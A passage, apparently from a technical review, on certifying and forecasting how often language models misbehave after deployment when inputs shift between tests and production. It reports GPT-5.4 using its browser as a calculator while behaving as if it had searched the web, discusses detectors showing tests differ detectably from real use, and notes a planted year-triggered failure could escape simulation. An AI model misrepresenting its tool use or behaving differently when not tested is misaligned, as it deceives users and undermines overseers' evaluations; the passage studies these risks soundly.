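as long as ρ² is at most 1 − √ε.

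Weber and colleagues handle sampling error separately from the shift. They use the sample to estimate the mean and variance of the loss under P, add a margin for error, and choose ρ independently. They don't build the ball around the sample, because every continuous distribution is at the maximum Hellinger distance from a finite list of points.

Weber and colleagues ran one test on 100,000 new mixes of classes, generated for an image dataset and a set of Yelp reviews, sometimes adding classes that had been missing. The actual error stayed within the certified limits, usually well below the upper one. The certificate is a theorem and the distances were known, so this test could show only how loose the certificate was. They attribute the gap below the upper limit partly to random mixes being unlikely to be the worst ones, and partly to the ball allowing many changes besides a new mix of classes.

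A second test produced much tighter limits. In the training images, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, so the classifier learned to rely on colour. In the shifted images, the colours were swapped. If a share s of images has swapped colours, then ρ² = 1 − √(1 − s). For a classifier with no errors under P, the error limit is then exactly s, and a classifier that gets every swapped image wrong reaches it. The certificate is accurate here because all the new inputs fall in the set of failures, which is the worst case on which it is based.

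The last term of the formula makes the limit too loose for a rare catastrophe because, as with a total variation ball, the term doesn't shrink with ε. At ρ = 0.1, it keeps the limit at about 2%. The sampling margin is also too large. Weber and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for the mean, which at their 99% confidence level gives a margin of 1.6 percentage points for 10,000 test examples, even if the network makes no errors on them.

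Outside constructed tests, the developer also has to find ρ. Weber and colleagues describe estimating ρ from data as largely an open problem. The classifier method again gives a lower bound, and OpenAI's detection rates imply that ρ is at least 0.82. At ρ = 0.82, a model that never failed in tests could still fail on 89% of production inputs.

Williams and colleagues reduced the shift itself. They took conversations with an older model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. When they used GPT-5.2 for both roles, the detector's rate of "evaluation" verdicts was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real production. The lower bound on the KL divergence implied by these rates is at most 0.04 nats, compared with 4.1 for the traditional tests. The actual divergence could be larger, but past conversations are clearly a better choice of P for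 forecasting ordinary use.

Researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. To isolate the effect of changing inputs, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from both the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 periods. The rate of misbehaviour differed between the two sets by at most about 2.5-fold in any category. Within a KL ball of radius 0.01 nats, a behaviour with a rate of 10 in 100,000 could become about 38 times as common. This is good evidence that ordinary changes in what users ask do not concentrate on the inputs that cause these failures.

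Williams and colleagues attribute a larger error mostly to differences between their simulation and the production system. In 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, about 21 times the forecast rate of 1.7. If a developer counts the differences between simulation and production as part of the input distribution, a likelihood-ratio limit of 5 would have been too low to cover this increase, although the KL divergence needed to produce it is less than 0.001 nats.

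Despite the small input shift, the simulation's forecasts were about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least half. Using WildChat conversations instead of recent ones raised the average error across several models from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. So even a gap of one to three years between input sources had a fairly mild effect on forecasts of these common failures.

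None of this establishes a safe limit for misbehaviours rarer than those studied. Most of those had rates between about 1 and 100 in 100,000, and many kinds of request could produce them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure in one of every 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but note that old conversations may not elicit failures that depend on a new tool or ability. A failure planted to trigger in a particular year could be missed for the same reason.
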